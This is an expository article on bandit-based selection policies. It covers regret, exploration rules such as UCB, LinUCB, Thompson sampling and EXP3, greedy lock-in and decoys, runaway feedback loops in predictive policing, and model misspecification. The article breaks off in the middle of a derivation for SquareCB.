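# How bandit-based selection policies fail and hold up under distribution shift and feedback loops

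## Choosing actions when only the chosen one is scored

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a program picks one of several options and observes only that option's reward. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. Medical trials originally motivated the model, with treatments as the options and patients as the rounds. William R. Thompson published an early method in 1933. Websites now use the same model to choose headlines, advertisements, search results and prices.

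A bandit-based selection policy is a rule that chooses actions when only the chosen one is scored, and updates itself from the rewards. Mathematicians have proved strong guarantees for these policies, but under conditions that deployed systems often break. The visitors or their tastes may change, which is distribution shift. The policy's own choices may also shape the data it learns from or the people it serves, which is a feedback loop. Knowing how the policies choose and what their guarantees depend on helps in judging how much harm either one does.

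### One visitor at a time

Take a news site that has three headlines (politics, sports and technology) and room to display one. The example adapts a case from Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, where a site picks a news topic for each visitor and counts a click within 20 seconds as a success. Each visit runs through the same loop:

1. The site observes a context xₜ, which is whatever it knows about visitor number t before choosing, such as device, location or time of day.
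2. The policy computes a probability for each headline and draws one headline, aₜ, according to those probabilities.
3. The visitor clicks or does not, and the site records a reward rₜ of 1 or 0.
4. The site stores the context, the headline, the reward and the probability pₜ(aₜ) with which the policy chose that headline, and the policy updates.

Each headline is called an action, or arm, and the probability in step 4 is the propensity of the chosen action. Seeing only that action's reward is called bandit feedback. A contextual bandit observes a context before it acts. Several methods divide by the propensity, so an error in it carries into everything computed afterwards. Slivkins lists ways real systems get it wrong. Some log the wrong probability. In others, a business rule overrides the policy's choice, and the log then shows the final headline instead of the one the policy drew.

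Supervised learning works with more information. A classifier trained on labelled photographs has the right answer for each one, so any other answer can be scored too. If the news site could see whether each visitor would have clicked on each of the three headlines, its task would reduce to a standard classification problem, as Slivkins shows. Under bandit feedback, the site is missing two thirds of those outcomes, and the policy's own choices determine which ones. Bandit policies are also harder to test. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, call their evaluation "frustratingly difficult" compared with that of supervised learning, because old logs hold rewards only for the articles an earlier policy showed.

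In full reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation in which the next action takes place, as a chess move changes the board, so the learner has to plan ahead. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) describes the contextual bandit as a one-step version of reinforcement learning. The bandit model assumes that what one visitor to the news site sees doesn't affect the next visit, so the policy only has to choose well for the current visitor. This assumption keeps the algorithms simple, but it can be false.

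### Regret

Suppose that half the visitors use phones and half use desktop computers, and that the true click probabilities, which the site does not know, are these:

| Visitor | Politics | Sports | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Desktop | 4% | 2% | 3% |

The best fixed policy shows sports to phone visitors and politics to desktop visitors, and it earns 4.5 clicks per hundred visits. "Fixed" means that the mapping from contexts to headlines stays the same from round to round. Different visitors may still see different headlines. Write μ(a | x) for the click probability of headline a in context x, and V for the average click probability of the best policy in some class that the analyst names in advance. Regret after T visitors is then

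R(T) = T · V − [ μ(a₁ | x₁) + μ(a₂ | x₂) + … + μ(a_T | x_T) ].

Regret depends on the policy class. If the class contains only "always politics", "always sports" and "always technology", the benchmark is "always sports", which gets 3.5 clicks per hundred visitors, and a site that shows sports to everybody has no regret. If the class instead contains all nine policies that map each of the two devices to one of the three headlines, the same site has a regret of one click per hundred visitors, which comes to 10,000 clicks in the first million visits and 100,000 in the first ten million.

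Regret is linear when the loss grows in proportion to traffic, which in practice means that more data does not repair the mistake. It is sublinear when the average regret per visit, R(T)/T, shrinks towards zero. For example, a policy whose regret equals the square root of T would lose 1,000 clicks over a million visits and about 3,160 over ten million, so its loss per visit would fall by about two thirds. A policy with sublinear regret can still start slowly, and the benchmark it is compared with can still be poor. Harder settings have stricter benchmarks. Dynamic regret compares the policy with the best action in each round, and policy regret accounts for how the environment would have reacted to other choices.

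### Three rules, one visitor

Any policy with low regret has to balance exploitation (showing the headline that looks best so far) against exploration (showing others to learn about them). Three families of rules do this differently. The table below compares them on a single round, in which a phone visitor arrives after the site has served 900 earlier phone visitors. The first four columns give the record for those 900, and the last three give what each rule computes from it.

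| Headline | Shown | Clicks | Click rate | Epsilon-greedy probability | UCB index | One Thompson draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Sports | 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 93.3% | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| Technology | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 5.1% |

Epsilon-greedy picks a headline uniformly at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the one with the highest observed click rate. With ε at 0.1, sports has a propensity of 0.9 + 0.1/3, or about 0.933, and each of the others has 0.033. A constant ε produces linear regret. Even a site that already knew the best headline would show random ones on a tenth of its phone visits. Those average 3.3 clicks per hundred instead of 5, so the site would lose about 1,670 clicks in every million phone visits. If ε instead shrinks roughly as t to the power −1/3, regret grows no faster than about T to the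 power 2/3, up to logarithmic factors. Slivkins points out that the exploration schedule still doesn't depend on the rewards so far. In the example, politics and technology get equal shares of exploration, although politics already looks weak after 400 showings and technology has had only 100.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules direct exploration toward the headlines whose click rates are most uncertain. They display the headline with the highest index, which is its observed average plus a bonus that shrinks as the headline is shown more often. In the standard version, UCB1, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of showings and n is the number for that headline. For the record above, this gives 0.18 for politics and sports and 0.37 for technology. These bonuses are several times larger than any click rate in the table because the formula is designed to work for every reward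 distribution between 0 and 1. In their experiments, Li and colleagues used α/√n instead and tuned α on one day of data. The table uses α = 0.3. Technology then has the highest index at 3.0% + 3.0% = 6.0%, ahead of sports at 4.0% + 1.5% = 5.5%. If thirteen phone visitors in a row ignored the technology headline, its index would drop below 5.5% and the site would show sports again.

The regret bound for UCB1 rests on the assumption that every true click probability lies within one bonus of its observed average, which the bonus formula makes very likely. The best headline's index is then at least its true click probability. The displayed headline's index is at least as high, and it exceeds that headline's own true click probability by at most two bonuses. Showing a worse headline therefore lowers the click probability by at most twice that headline's current bonus. It follows that a headline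 whose click probability is Δ below the best can appear at most about 8 ln T / Δ² times. Summed over K headlines, the regret grows only with the logarithm of T when the gaps are fixed, and at worst with √(K T log T). For a gap of two percentage points and a million visitors, the bound still allows some 276,000 showings of the worse headline, which is one reason to tune the bonus in practice.

A separate record for each context stops working once contexts have many features, since hardly any two visitors match. LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues introduced, assumes instead that the click probability of each headline is a linear function of the visitor's features, xᵀθₐ, with an unknown coefficient vector θₐ for headline a. For each headline it does the following:

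1. It keeps a matrix Aₐ, equal to the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over all visitors who saw the headline, and a vector bₐ, equal to the sum of the feature vectors x of those visitors who clicked.
2. It computes the ridge estimate θ̂ₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ. This is least squares with a pull towards zero, and the identity matrix supplies the pull, which also keeps the calculation possible when data are scarce.
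3. It computes the index xᵀθ̂ₐ + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x) for the current visitor.

The policy then shows the headline with the highest index. The square root is large when few past viewers of the headline resembled the current visitor. If the features only mark the device, with x = (1, 0) for a phone, the technology headline gets an estimate of 3/101 and a bonus of 0.3/√101. These add up to 5.96%, almost exactly the plain UCB index. LinUCB improves on plain UCB when visitors share features. Suppose x contains a constant 1 and a marker for evening visits, and the technology headline was shown all 100 times in daytime. For an evening visitor, the bonus is then about 0.30, ten times the daytime value, so LinUCB will try the headline.

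On a log of more than 33 million events from the Yahoo front page, Li and colleagues found that LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit without contexts, and that the advantage grew when data were scarcer. The model described each user with only six numbers, and clicks are unlikely to be exactly linear in them. Slivkins also notes that the algorithm tends to work well in practice when linearity fails. The theory does not explain this. The bonus formula also assumes that clicks are independent of one another given the contexts, which is harder to justify when the policy uses yesterday's clicks to choose today's headline.

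Thompson sampling starts with a prior distribution over each headline's click probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. With a uniform prior, c clicks in n showings give a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + c and 1 + n − c, so technology has Beta(4, 98) and sports has Beta(17, 385). To explore, the policy draws one value at random from each headline's distribution for each visitor and shows the headline with the highest draw. Technology has the highest draw in the last column of the table. Over many repetitions, it would win about two times in five because its distribution is wide, while politics would win only a few times in a hundred. This share of wins is the headline's propensity, which the site usually has to estimate by simulation. UCB is deterministic apart from ties, so for this visitor its propensity is 1 for technology and 0 for the rest, and its log contains no direct evidence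 about how similar visitors would have responded to the other headlines at that moment.

### EXP3 and rewards that are not random draws

The rules so far assume that a headline's past showings are representative of how it will do next. If sports drew 6% during a tournament and draws 1% now, an overall average of 4% describes neither period. EXP3 is an algorithm for cases where this assumption may not hold. It assigns a loss of 1 when a visitor does not click and 0 when one does. Each headline has a weight, and the policy draws a headline with probability proportional to its weight. It then estimates a loss for all three headlines. The displayed headline gets its actual loss divided by its propensity, and the other two get zero. Finally, the policy multiplies each headline's weight by (1 − η) raised to the power of its estimated loss, where η is a small step size.

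Say the probabilities are 0.2 for politics, 0.5 for sports and 0.3 for technology, the draw falls on technology, and the visitor does not click. The estimated cost of technology is 1/0.3, or 3.33. With η = 0.1 its weight shrinks by a factor of 0.70, and the new probabilities are about 0.22, 0.55 and 0.23. (A run over a million visitors would use a far smaller η.)

The estimate is right on average, even though it assigns technology a loss of 3.33 for one missed click. Let c be the loss that technology would incur with this particular visitor. With probability 0.3 the policy shows technology and the estimate is c/0.3. With probability 0.7 it shows something else and the estimate is 0. The average is 0.3 × c/0.3 = c. This holds however c was determined, so the estimates would still be unbiased if an opponent had fixed every future visitor's response to every headline before the site opened,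 in whatever pattern would do the most damage. The argument relies only on the randomness of the policy's own draw, whose probabilities the site knows exactly. A sample average, by contrast, is informative about the next visitor only if that visitor resembles the earlier ones.

This protection makes the estimates noisy. A headline with a propensity of 0.01 gets an estimated loss of either 0 or as much as 100. Even so, EXP3 keeps its expected regret against the best single headline in hindsight within a constant times √(K T log K), close to what UCB1 achieves when rewards are random draws from fixed distributions. A related algorithm, EXP4, does the same for contexts by weighting whole policies instead of headlines. For the nine device policies, the bound in Slivkins is about 8,900 lost clicks over a million visitors, hardly better than the 10,000 lost by showing sports to everybody. Over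 a hundred million visitors, the bound is about 89,000, while showing sports to everybody loses a million. The benchmark is still one fixed headline or policy, which may do badly in every period, and the sealed list rules out visitors whose responses depend on what the site showed before. EXP4's running time is also proportional to the number of policies, which makes it impractical for large classes.

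### Five assumptions behind the guarantees

None of these algorithms, in its standard form, checks whether the conditions of its theorem hold. The site also cannot calculate its regret from a log, because the formula contains unknown click probabilities. Qin and Zhang state two common conditions: the true reward function lies in the learner's function class, and contexts are drawn independently from one distribution. They treat faulty models, corrupted rewards and shifting contexts as departures that need their own analysis. The usual guarantees rest on five assumptions, though each algorithm depends on them to a different degree.

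1. Enough exploration. The policy keeps trying every action, in every kind of context, often enough to correct a wrong estimate. On the news site a breach looks like this: the first twenty phone visitors ignore the technology headline, and a purely greedy policy never shows it to a phone visitor again.

2. Realizability. The true mean-reward function belongs to the class that the learner fits. A breach occurs if the site fits a straight line in age to clicks on politics, when the youngest and the oldest readers click and those in between do not.

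3. Unchanging contexts and rewards. The mix of visitors stays the same, and so does the mean reward of each action in each context. The site breaches this when a link on a social network brings in a crowd of teenagers (a context shift), or when a tournament ends and interest in sports collapses (reward drift). Slivkins grants that real applications have only stretches of near-stability. As a rule of thumb for linear policies, he asks that the clicks in one such stretch far outnumber the actions multiplied by the features. His example site, with 100 visitors a second and a stable week, would collect at least 1.2 million clicks against a product of 12, so it has room to spare, but a small site with hundreds of features may have none.

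4. No effect of actions on later rewards. What the policy shows now does not alter how anyone responds afterwards. The breach here is a month of alarming headlines after which regular readers trust the site less and click less on everything.

5. A reward that measures what is wanted. The number that the policy maximizes tracks the outcome that its owners care about. A click is only a proxy reward, a recorded signal that stands in for that outcome, and the breach is a misleading headline that wins the most clicks from people who leave after five seconds and never subscribe.

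## Feedback through the data: how a policy locks in its own mistakes

A bandit policy can fail even when its environment doesn't change. When it stops choosing an action, it stops receiving data about that action, so a wrong estimate stays wrong. In this kind of feedback, called a data loop, the policy's choices affect which data it learns from but not the contexts or rewards.

Suppose two actions give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A greedy policy tries each action once, then always plays the one with the higher average reward, breaking ties at random. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better action gives 0 on its only trial and the worse action gives 1. The policy then never tries the better action again, because the worse action's average can fall but never reach 0, while the better action's average stays at 0. Each later round loses 0.1 in expected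 reward, so expected regret grows by at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per round indefinitely.

The actual loss is larger. Both first trials can also fail, again with probability 0.2, and the policy then picks at random until one action pays. It keeps choosing that action from then on, and the action is the worse one in 0.5/1.1, or 45%, of these cases. The two cases together give a lock-in probability of about 0.29 and an average loss of about 29,000 rewards over a million rounds. Both figures are minimums, because the policy can also permanently drop the better action after both first trials pay. Most runs lose very little, but those that lock in the worse action early lose about 100,000 rewards.

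More trials at the start help less than one might expect. If the policy first tries each action ten times, the probability that the better action fails every time is only about 0.0001, but greedy choice can also fail when the better action has done only somewhat badly. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved a lower bound on the failure probability that scales with the gap between the two mean rewards and essentially does not decline exponentially with the number of initial trials. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that for any exploration schedule of fixed length, there is a problem with rewards of 0 and 1 on which greedy choice afterwards has linear regret.

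A small bonus for uncertainty does not remove the problem either. Banihashem and colleagues consider all rules that score an action within about √(η/n) of its average after n trials, where η is a constant. Such a rule locks in a worse action with probability at least e^(−Cη) for some constant C, so its regret is still linear. UCB1 avoids this because its bonus grows with the logarithm of time. The tuned bonus α/√n in the headline example, with α fixed at 0.3, does not grow this way, so it lacks that protection. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty leads to failure about as often as plain greedy choice.

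### Decoys and self-identifiability

In the example, rewards from one action give no information about the other. Suppose instead that the policy's designer knows the two success probabilities add up to 1.1. A policy stuck on the worse action would eventually estimate that action's success probability at 0.5, infer that the other's is 0.6, and switch. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) develops this observation into an exact criterion for when greedy choice succeeds.

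They give the learner a finite class F of reward functions that contains the true function f\*, so realizability holds. After some initial data, the greedy policy fits the function in F with the smallest squared error and plays the best action under that function. Two definitions decide what happens:

- A problem is self-identifiable if, for every suboptimal action a, knowing the exact mean reward f\*(a) is enough to conclude from F that a is suboptimal.
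- A decoy is a function g in F whose best action b is suboptimal in truth, and which has the correct mean reward for b. In symbols, g(b) = f\*(b) < f\*(a\*), where a\* is the truly best action.

A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. If F allows any pair of mean rewards in steps of 0.1, the pair (0.3, 0.5) is a decoy for the true pair (0.6, 0.5). A policy whose estimates match the decoy plays the second action and gets an average reward of 0.5, as predicted. If F contains only pairs that sum to 1.1, no decoy exists.

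Let K be the number of actions and T₀ the number of initial rounds. Let Γ(f) be the smallest non-zero difference between f and any other function in F on any action. Theorem 3 of the paper has two halves:

(a) If the problem is self-identifiable, greedy regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ(f\*))² · O(log t), whatever the initial data.

If the problem has a decoy g and the initial data consist of one sample per action, then the greedy policy plays the decoy's action in every later round with probability at least e^(−O(K/Γ(g)²)).

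For part (a), suppose the policy has played a suboptimal action a about K/Γ² times, up to logarithmic factors. The average observed reward for a is then very likely within Γ/2 of its true mean. Any function that assigns a different mean to a is off by at least Γ, so with that many observations it fits worse than the true function. The fitted function must therefore have the right value for a. Self-identifiability then implies that a is not the best action under the fitted function, so the policy does not play it.

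The proof of part (b) relies on two unlucky events. In the first, the single initial sample of every action other than the decoy's falls within Γ/2 of the decoy's value for that action. In the second, the running average of the decoy's action stays within Γ/2 of its true mean forever. The first event has positive probability because the theorem assumes Gaussian reward noise, so a single sample can take any value. The second also has positive probability, and the two are independent because they concern different actions. When both happen, the decoy fits the data best in every round.

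Part (b) establishes that regret is linear, but its bound on how often this happens is very weak. With two actions and Γ = 0.1, the exponent in that bound is around −200 before constants, whereas lock-in happens at least 29% of the time in the coin-like example above. Greedy choice succeeds under self-identifiability because the problem is easy. Slivkins and colleagues show that any algorithm gets sublinear regret in that case if it avoids actions that its data have already shown to be suboptimal. They also find decoys for almost all instances of several standard problems without contexts, including those with linear rewards.

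### Why varied contexts can help

With contexts, a greedy policy may learn about actions it rarely takes. In one common linear model, each headline a has a feature vector x(a) that varies from visit to visit, and its mean reward is x(a)ᵀθ, where all headlines share the coefficient vector θ. If each headline's features vary in every direction, independently of the other headlines, then any policy gets data on enough different vectors to determine θ completely. Clicks on the displayed headlines then reveal the value of the others, so no decoy can exist. Slivkins and colleagues note that the variation can be tiny. Earlier work found a regret bound of about √T/σ when random noise of size σ perturbs the features, so less variation means slower learning.

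The argument fails if one headline has a feature that no other headline shares. Let the true θ be (0.5, 1), in arbitrary reward units. Suppose the technology headline always has the features (0, 1), while the other headlines have a first feature between −1 and 1 and a second feature of 0. Technology earns 1 and the others earn at most 0.5. A policy that estimates θ as (0.5, −1) predicts the other headlines' rewards perfectly and never shows technology, so it never collects the data that would correct its estimate.

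LinUCB fits separate coefficients for each headline, so clicks on politics headlines don't change its estimates for technology headlines. Varied contexts can still help. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies greedy choice with separate coefficients for each action. When visitors differ enough, every action looks best for some of them, so the greedy policy keeps sampling every action without trying to explore.

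### How greedy choice does in experiments

The largest test of these ideas gives greedy choice a good record. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, turned more than 500 classification datasets into bandit problems by treating the labels as actions and hiding the loss of every action except the chosen one. They compared greedy choice with four exploring methods:

- RegCB, a confidence-bound method that includes LinUCB as a special case.
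- Cover-NU, which trains several policies to choose differently and explores only among the actions they choose.
- Bagging, which approximates Thompson sampling with policies trained on resampled data.
- Epsilon-greedy.

The table gives the number of datasets on which greedy choice was significantly better minus the number on which it was significantly worse.

| Datasets | RegCB | Cover-NU | Bagging | Epsilon-greedy |
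|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 held-out datasets, losses coded −1 and 0 | −7 | +10 | +50 | +54 |
| Same datasets, losses coded 0 and 1 | −64 | −17 | +36 | +52 |
| 89 held-out datasets with 3 or more actions | −5 | −6 | +22 | +18 |
| 36 held-out datasets with 10 or more actions | +1 | −4 | +15 | +7 |
| 13 large held-out datasets that are easy to classify | +2 | +8 | +5 | +12 |
| 530 datasets, all settings tuned on each | −30 | −93 | −22 | +58 |

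All rows except the second use the −1 and 0 coding. Greedy choice beats epsilon-greedy in every row, which suggests that random exploration often hurts performance more than it helps. How greedy choice compares with the better exploration methods depends on the setup. Changing how the losses are coded moves greedy choice from close behind RegCB to far behind it. Tuning every method on each dataset also favours the exploration methods, although Bietti and colleagues point out that greedy choice has fewer settings to tune.

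Context diversity is a more likely explanation for the greedy learner's good results than the large number of two-label datasets in the benchmark. Of the 525 ordinary classification datasets, 404 have only two labels, and exactly one label is right each time, so the two mean rewards add up to a known total, as in the example without a decoy. But the greedy learner did not use this fact, and it also did respectably on the datasets with three or more actions. Bietti and colleagues suggest context diversity as an explanation, along with the noise of incremental learning and random tie-breaking, but they did not test which of these was responsible. On small datasets, greedy choice and RegCB sometimes struggled to find a good policy, and on some datasets both lost clearly to Cover-NU. Every dataset was also stationary, so the results do not cover changing rewards.

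Greedy choice has another advantage when the policy runs for only a limited time. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) studies a greedy policy that scores each action as (S + α)/(N + β), where S counts its successes and N its trials. The constants α and β act as imaginary past successes and trials. Increasing them makes lock-in exponentially rarer but lengthens the time the policy keeps trying worse actions.

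In the two-action example, setting α = β = 10 starts each action with ten imaginary successes in ten trials. The policy can drop the better action for good only if that action's score falls below 0.5, which requires its real failures to exceed its real successes by 11 at some point. The chance of this is (0.4/0.6)¹¹, or about 1.2%, against at least 29% for plain greedy choice. The worse action needs roughly 40 trials before its score falls below 0.6, which loses about four rewards. Over 10,000 rounds, lock-in loses at most about 12 rewards on average, while plain greedy choice loses at least 290. Zhou and colleagues report that, with well-chosen constants, such policies matched or beat Thompson sampling and other leading methods in simulations. However, if the constants stay fixed, the expected loss from lock-in still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their analysis also covers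 only unchanging rewards without contexts.

### Patrols that follow their own records

A data loop can also arise when a policy never stops trying an action but misreads how much data it has on each. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed software that sends police to districts according to past crime records. Their simplest model has one officer, two districts, and an urn with balls of two colours:

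1. The officer draws a ball at random, goes to the district of that colour, and returns the ball to the urn.
2. In district A the officer discovers an incident with probability λ_A, and in district B with probability λ_B.
3. If the officer discovers an incident, the urn gets one more ball of that district's colour.

Only the patrolled district can produce a record. Suppose the two rates are equal and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first recorded incident is equally likely to come from either district, and it adds a ball of that district's colour, so the next record comes from the same district with probability 2/3. After two records, the splits 2–0, 1–1 and 0–2 each have probability 1/3, and after n records every split is still equally likely. The long-run share of patrols going to district A is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which gives a 20% chance that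 one of two identical districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. Starting with 50 balls of each colour keeps the share near one half, but an urn that starts with a biased record tends to preserve the bias.

If the districts' crime rates differ at all, the share of patrols sent to the district with the higher rate tends to 1. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%. Convergence can be extremely slow. The 11% district's ball count grows roughly as the 1.1 power of the other's, so the ratio between the counts increases tenfold only after the 10% district's count has grown ten-billion-fold. Until then, early luck influences patrols much more than the difference in crime does.

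If a bandit policy's reward were discovered incidents, it would have no regret from sending every patrol to the 11% district. Ensign and colleagues instead judge the result by whether each district's share of patrols matches its share of crime, which would require a split of 48 to 52. The urn misses that split because it counts incidents without accounting for how many patrols each district received. A click rate avoids this particular error because it divides clicks by showings.

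Weighting each record by the inverse of its propensity, as EXP3 does with its losses, makes the same correction. Each district then gains balls in proportion to its incident rate, however often the officer visits it. If both districts have a rate of 10% and A gets 90% of the patrols, the officer records about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B over 1,000 days. Dividing these counts by 0.9 and 0.1 gives about 100 for each district. Ensign and colleagues mainly use an equivalent method that discards records at random. For two districts, it keeps each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols, which leaves about nine records from each district in this example.

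This weighting makes the estimates noisier. In this example, the standard deviation is about 10 for A's corrected count but about 31 for B's, because each of B's few records has a weight of 10. If B gets only 1% of the patrols, it yields one record on average, and its corrected count has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100. In 37% of such periods, B yields no records at all. If B gets no patrols, there is nothing to weight. Weighting also can't correct data from a purely greedy policy, because every action the policy chooses has propensity 1, so the data stay unchanged. The usual precaution, described by Bietti and colleagues, is to give every action some minimum probability.

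Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with data on drug crime in Oakland. The two districts with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, and based on estimates of drug use, the first should get 56.7% of the patrols. In the simulation, which also let old records expire, every patrol eventually went to the first district when the urn was uncorrected. With the correction, the district's share settled around 56.7%. When the simulation also included crimes reported by residents, weighted the same as discovered crimes, the error shrank but did not disappear. Their formula gives the first district about 60% of the patrols in that case.

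Ensign and colleagues then ran PredPol, a commercial prediction program, on simulated crime for a year at a time. Its uncorrected predictions varied widely between runs. After they filtered the records, the predictions centred on the right ratio but remained noisy. The correction assumes that officers discover incidents, and residents report them, at rates that match the true crime rates. They acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime. Inverse weighting cannot remove that bias, because it corrects only for where the officers went.

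### Who pays for exploration

Exploration supplies the missing data, and the two-action example needs only a little of it. Once its estimates are accurate, epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 plays the worse action in 5% of rounds and loses an average of 0.005 a round, less than a fifth of the average loss from plain greedy choice. Greedy choice concentrates its losses in the runs where it settles on the worse action, while exploration gives a small number of people in every run an option that is estimated to be worse for them.

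Slivkins and colleagues call this burden potentially unfair, because the person who receives the exploratory action takes the risk and mostly later users benefit. Bastani and colleagues note that exploration may be costly or even unethical, which makes greedy policies attractive where contexts vary enough to support them. In other settings the operator cannot impose exploration at all. Customers who read reviews and buy the best-rated product together form a greedy policy that nobody designed, and a good product with a few bad early reviews may never recover. Banihashem and colleagues show that a minority of optimists, who voluntarily take the risk of trying uncertain products, can largely prevent this. If a fraction q of customers are optimists, regret is at most of order η/q plus a linear term that shrinks exponentially as their optimism η increases.

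Exploration that spares users bad options can leave the operator with less useful data. Methods such as Cover-NU avoid actions that look clearly bad, and in the benchmark they usually did better than uniform exploration. But their logs contain little or nothing about the actions they avoid. When Bietti and colleagues used the logs to estimate how a policy that chooses at random would have done, epsilon-greedy's logs gave much better estimates than those of greedy choice, RegCB or Cover-NU. An operator who expects to evaluate other policies on old logs therefore has a reason to show some users options that the current policy would rule out.

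## Reward models that cannot represent the true rewards

Greedy policies lock in mistakes because they lack data on the better action. A policy can also choose badly despite having plenty of data on every action, if no function in its model class matches the true mean rewards. This mismatch is called model misspecification, or a failure of realizability.

Researchers also use the term "reward misspecification" when the recorded reward is only a proxy for the goal. That problem needs a different remedy, because a richer model class only helps a policy that maximizes clicks get more clicks.

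### More data, same mistake

Suppose a single feature describes two actions, with value 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The policy models the mean reward as θ times the feature. The true mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, so the first action is better by 0.1. After n₁ trials of the first action and n₂ of the second, and leaving noise aside, least squares gives

θ̂ = (1 · 0.6 · n₁ + 2 · 0.5 · n₂) / (n₁ + 4n₂).

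This is a weighted average of 0.6, the value of θ that fits the first action, and 0.25, the value that fits the second. It is positive whatever the counts are, so the predicted reward of the second action is always twice that of the first. The policy therefore picks the second action and earns 0.1 less per round than it would with the first. Random exploration doesn't help, because trials of the first action pull θ̂ up towards 0.6, which raises the prediction for the second action twice as much as the prediction for the first.

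LinUCB fails too. With one feature, its matrix A is the number 1 + n₁ + 4n₂, and the index of an action with feature x is x(θ̂ + α/√A). The second action's index is therefore twice the first's, so LinUCB never tries the first action. UCB1 would return to the first action because it keeps a separate average and bonus for each action, whereas in LinUCB every trial of the second action shrinks both bonuses. LinUCB's confidence interval for θ accounts for noisy rewards and limited data, but not for a wrong reward model. With α = 1, a thousand trials of the second action narrow the interval to about 0.25 ± 0.016, which puts the first action's mean reward between 0.23 and 0.27 when it is really 0.6.

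Adding a constant term fixes this small case, because the model 0.7 − 0.1 × feature fits both actions exactly. In larger problems, the designer usually doesn't know which term is missing.

### Good fits that the policy's own data spoil

A misspecified model can also start well and get worse. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) describes a problem in which the context x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One action gives an average reward of 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while the other always gives 0.5. The learner fits a straight line in x to each action's rewards. With data from random choices, the first action's line is 1.5x − 0.25, which crosses 0.5 exactly at x = 0.5. This line is inaccurate for most values of x, but choosing the action with the higher predicted reward is still best in every context.

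A policy that acts on these lines stops collecting data on the step-shaped action for x below 0.5. Above 0.5 that action always gives a reward of 1, so its fitted line moves towards a flat 1 as new data come in. A flat line at 1 is above 0.5 everywhere, so the policy then picks the step-shaped action in every context, with an average regret of 0.25 per round. In simulations by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, LinUCB came close to the good lines after a few hundred rounds, but its regret per round then rose again.

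Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey found in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) that FALCON+, an algorithm that refits its model after increasingly long epochs, alternates between good and bad models on the same problem. In an epoch with a good model, it chooses well but collects lopsided data, which produce a bad model for the next epoch. The bad model's mistakes then produce varied data, which lead to another good model. Averaged over 50 runs, regret per round first fell and later rose.

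The misfit can be tiny on average and still cause large losses. In another construction from *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability*, one action has a reward of 0.1, except in a narrow band of contexts at the top of the range, where its reward is 1. The other action's reward falls linearly from 1 at the bottom of the range. Lines fitted to random data again give the optimal policy, which picks the first action only inside the band. In data from that policy, the first action's reward is always 1, so its refitted line is flat at 1 and the next policy picks it everywhere. This new policy loses at least 0.4275 per round, however narrow the band is. When LinUCB is given data from the optimal policy, its confidence intervals shrink around the same bad fit.

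### Two measures of misfit

The usual measure of misspecification is uniform, with the level ε defined as the smallest worst-case error, over all contexts and actions, that any function in the class F can achieve. In the two-action example, the best θ is about 0.37, which gives an ε of about 0.23. In the band example, ε is at least 0.45 however narrow the band is, because a straight line must be off by at least half of the 0.9 jump on one side of it.

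Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, use an average instead. For each round they take the largest squared error among the available actions. They average these over the rounds that actually occur, take the square root, and choose the function in F that makes the result smallest. If the band covers 0.1% of contexts, this average level is typically below 0.03. A guarantee stated in terms of it is worth far more than one stated in terms of 0.45. (Some analyses also treat drift as misspecification, counting the change in rewards as model error.)

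### SquareCB

A policy can limit the damage by never becoming too sure of its model. SquareCB, which Dylan Foster and Alexander Rakhlin introduced in *Beyond UCB* (2020), separates prediction from choice. In each round a regression algorithm predicts the reward of all K actions. Every action a other than the predicted best then gets the probability

p(a) = 1 / (K + γ × predicted gap),

where the predicted gap is the distance between that action's prediction and the highest one. The predicted best action gets whatever probability is left. This rule is called inverse-gap weighting. Larger values of γ mean less exploration.

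For predictions of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 and γ = 20, the calculation is:

| Prediction | Gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 − 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/(3 + 2) = 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1/(3 + 10) = 0.08 |

Exploration stays cheap, because each of the other actions has a probability multiplied by its gap of less than 1/γ. It also catches errors that matter. Suppose an action has a predicted gap g, and its true reward exceeds its prediction by u. If the prediction for the leading action is right, the policy misses out on u − g by staying with the leader. The underrated action adds p(a)u² = u²/(K + γg) to the policy's expected squared prediction error, and for every value of u

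u − g ≤ K/γ + (γ/4) · u²/(K + γg).

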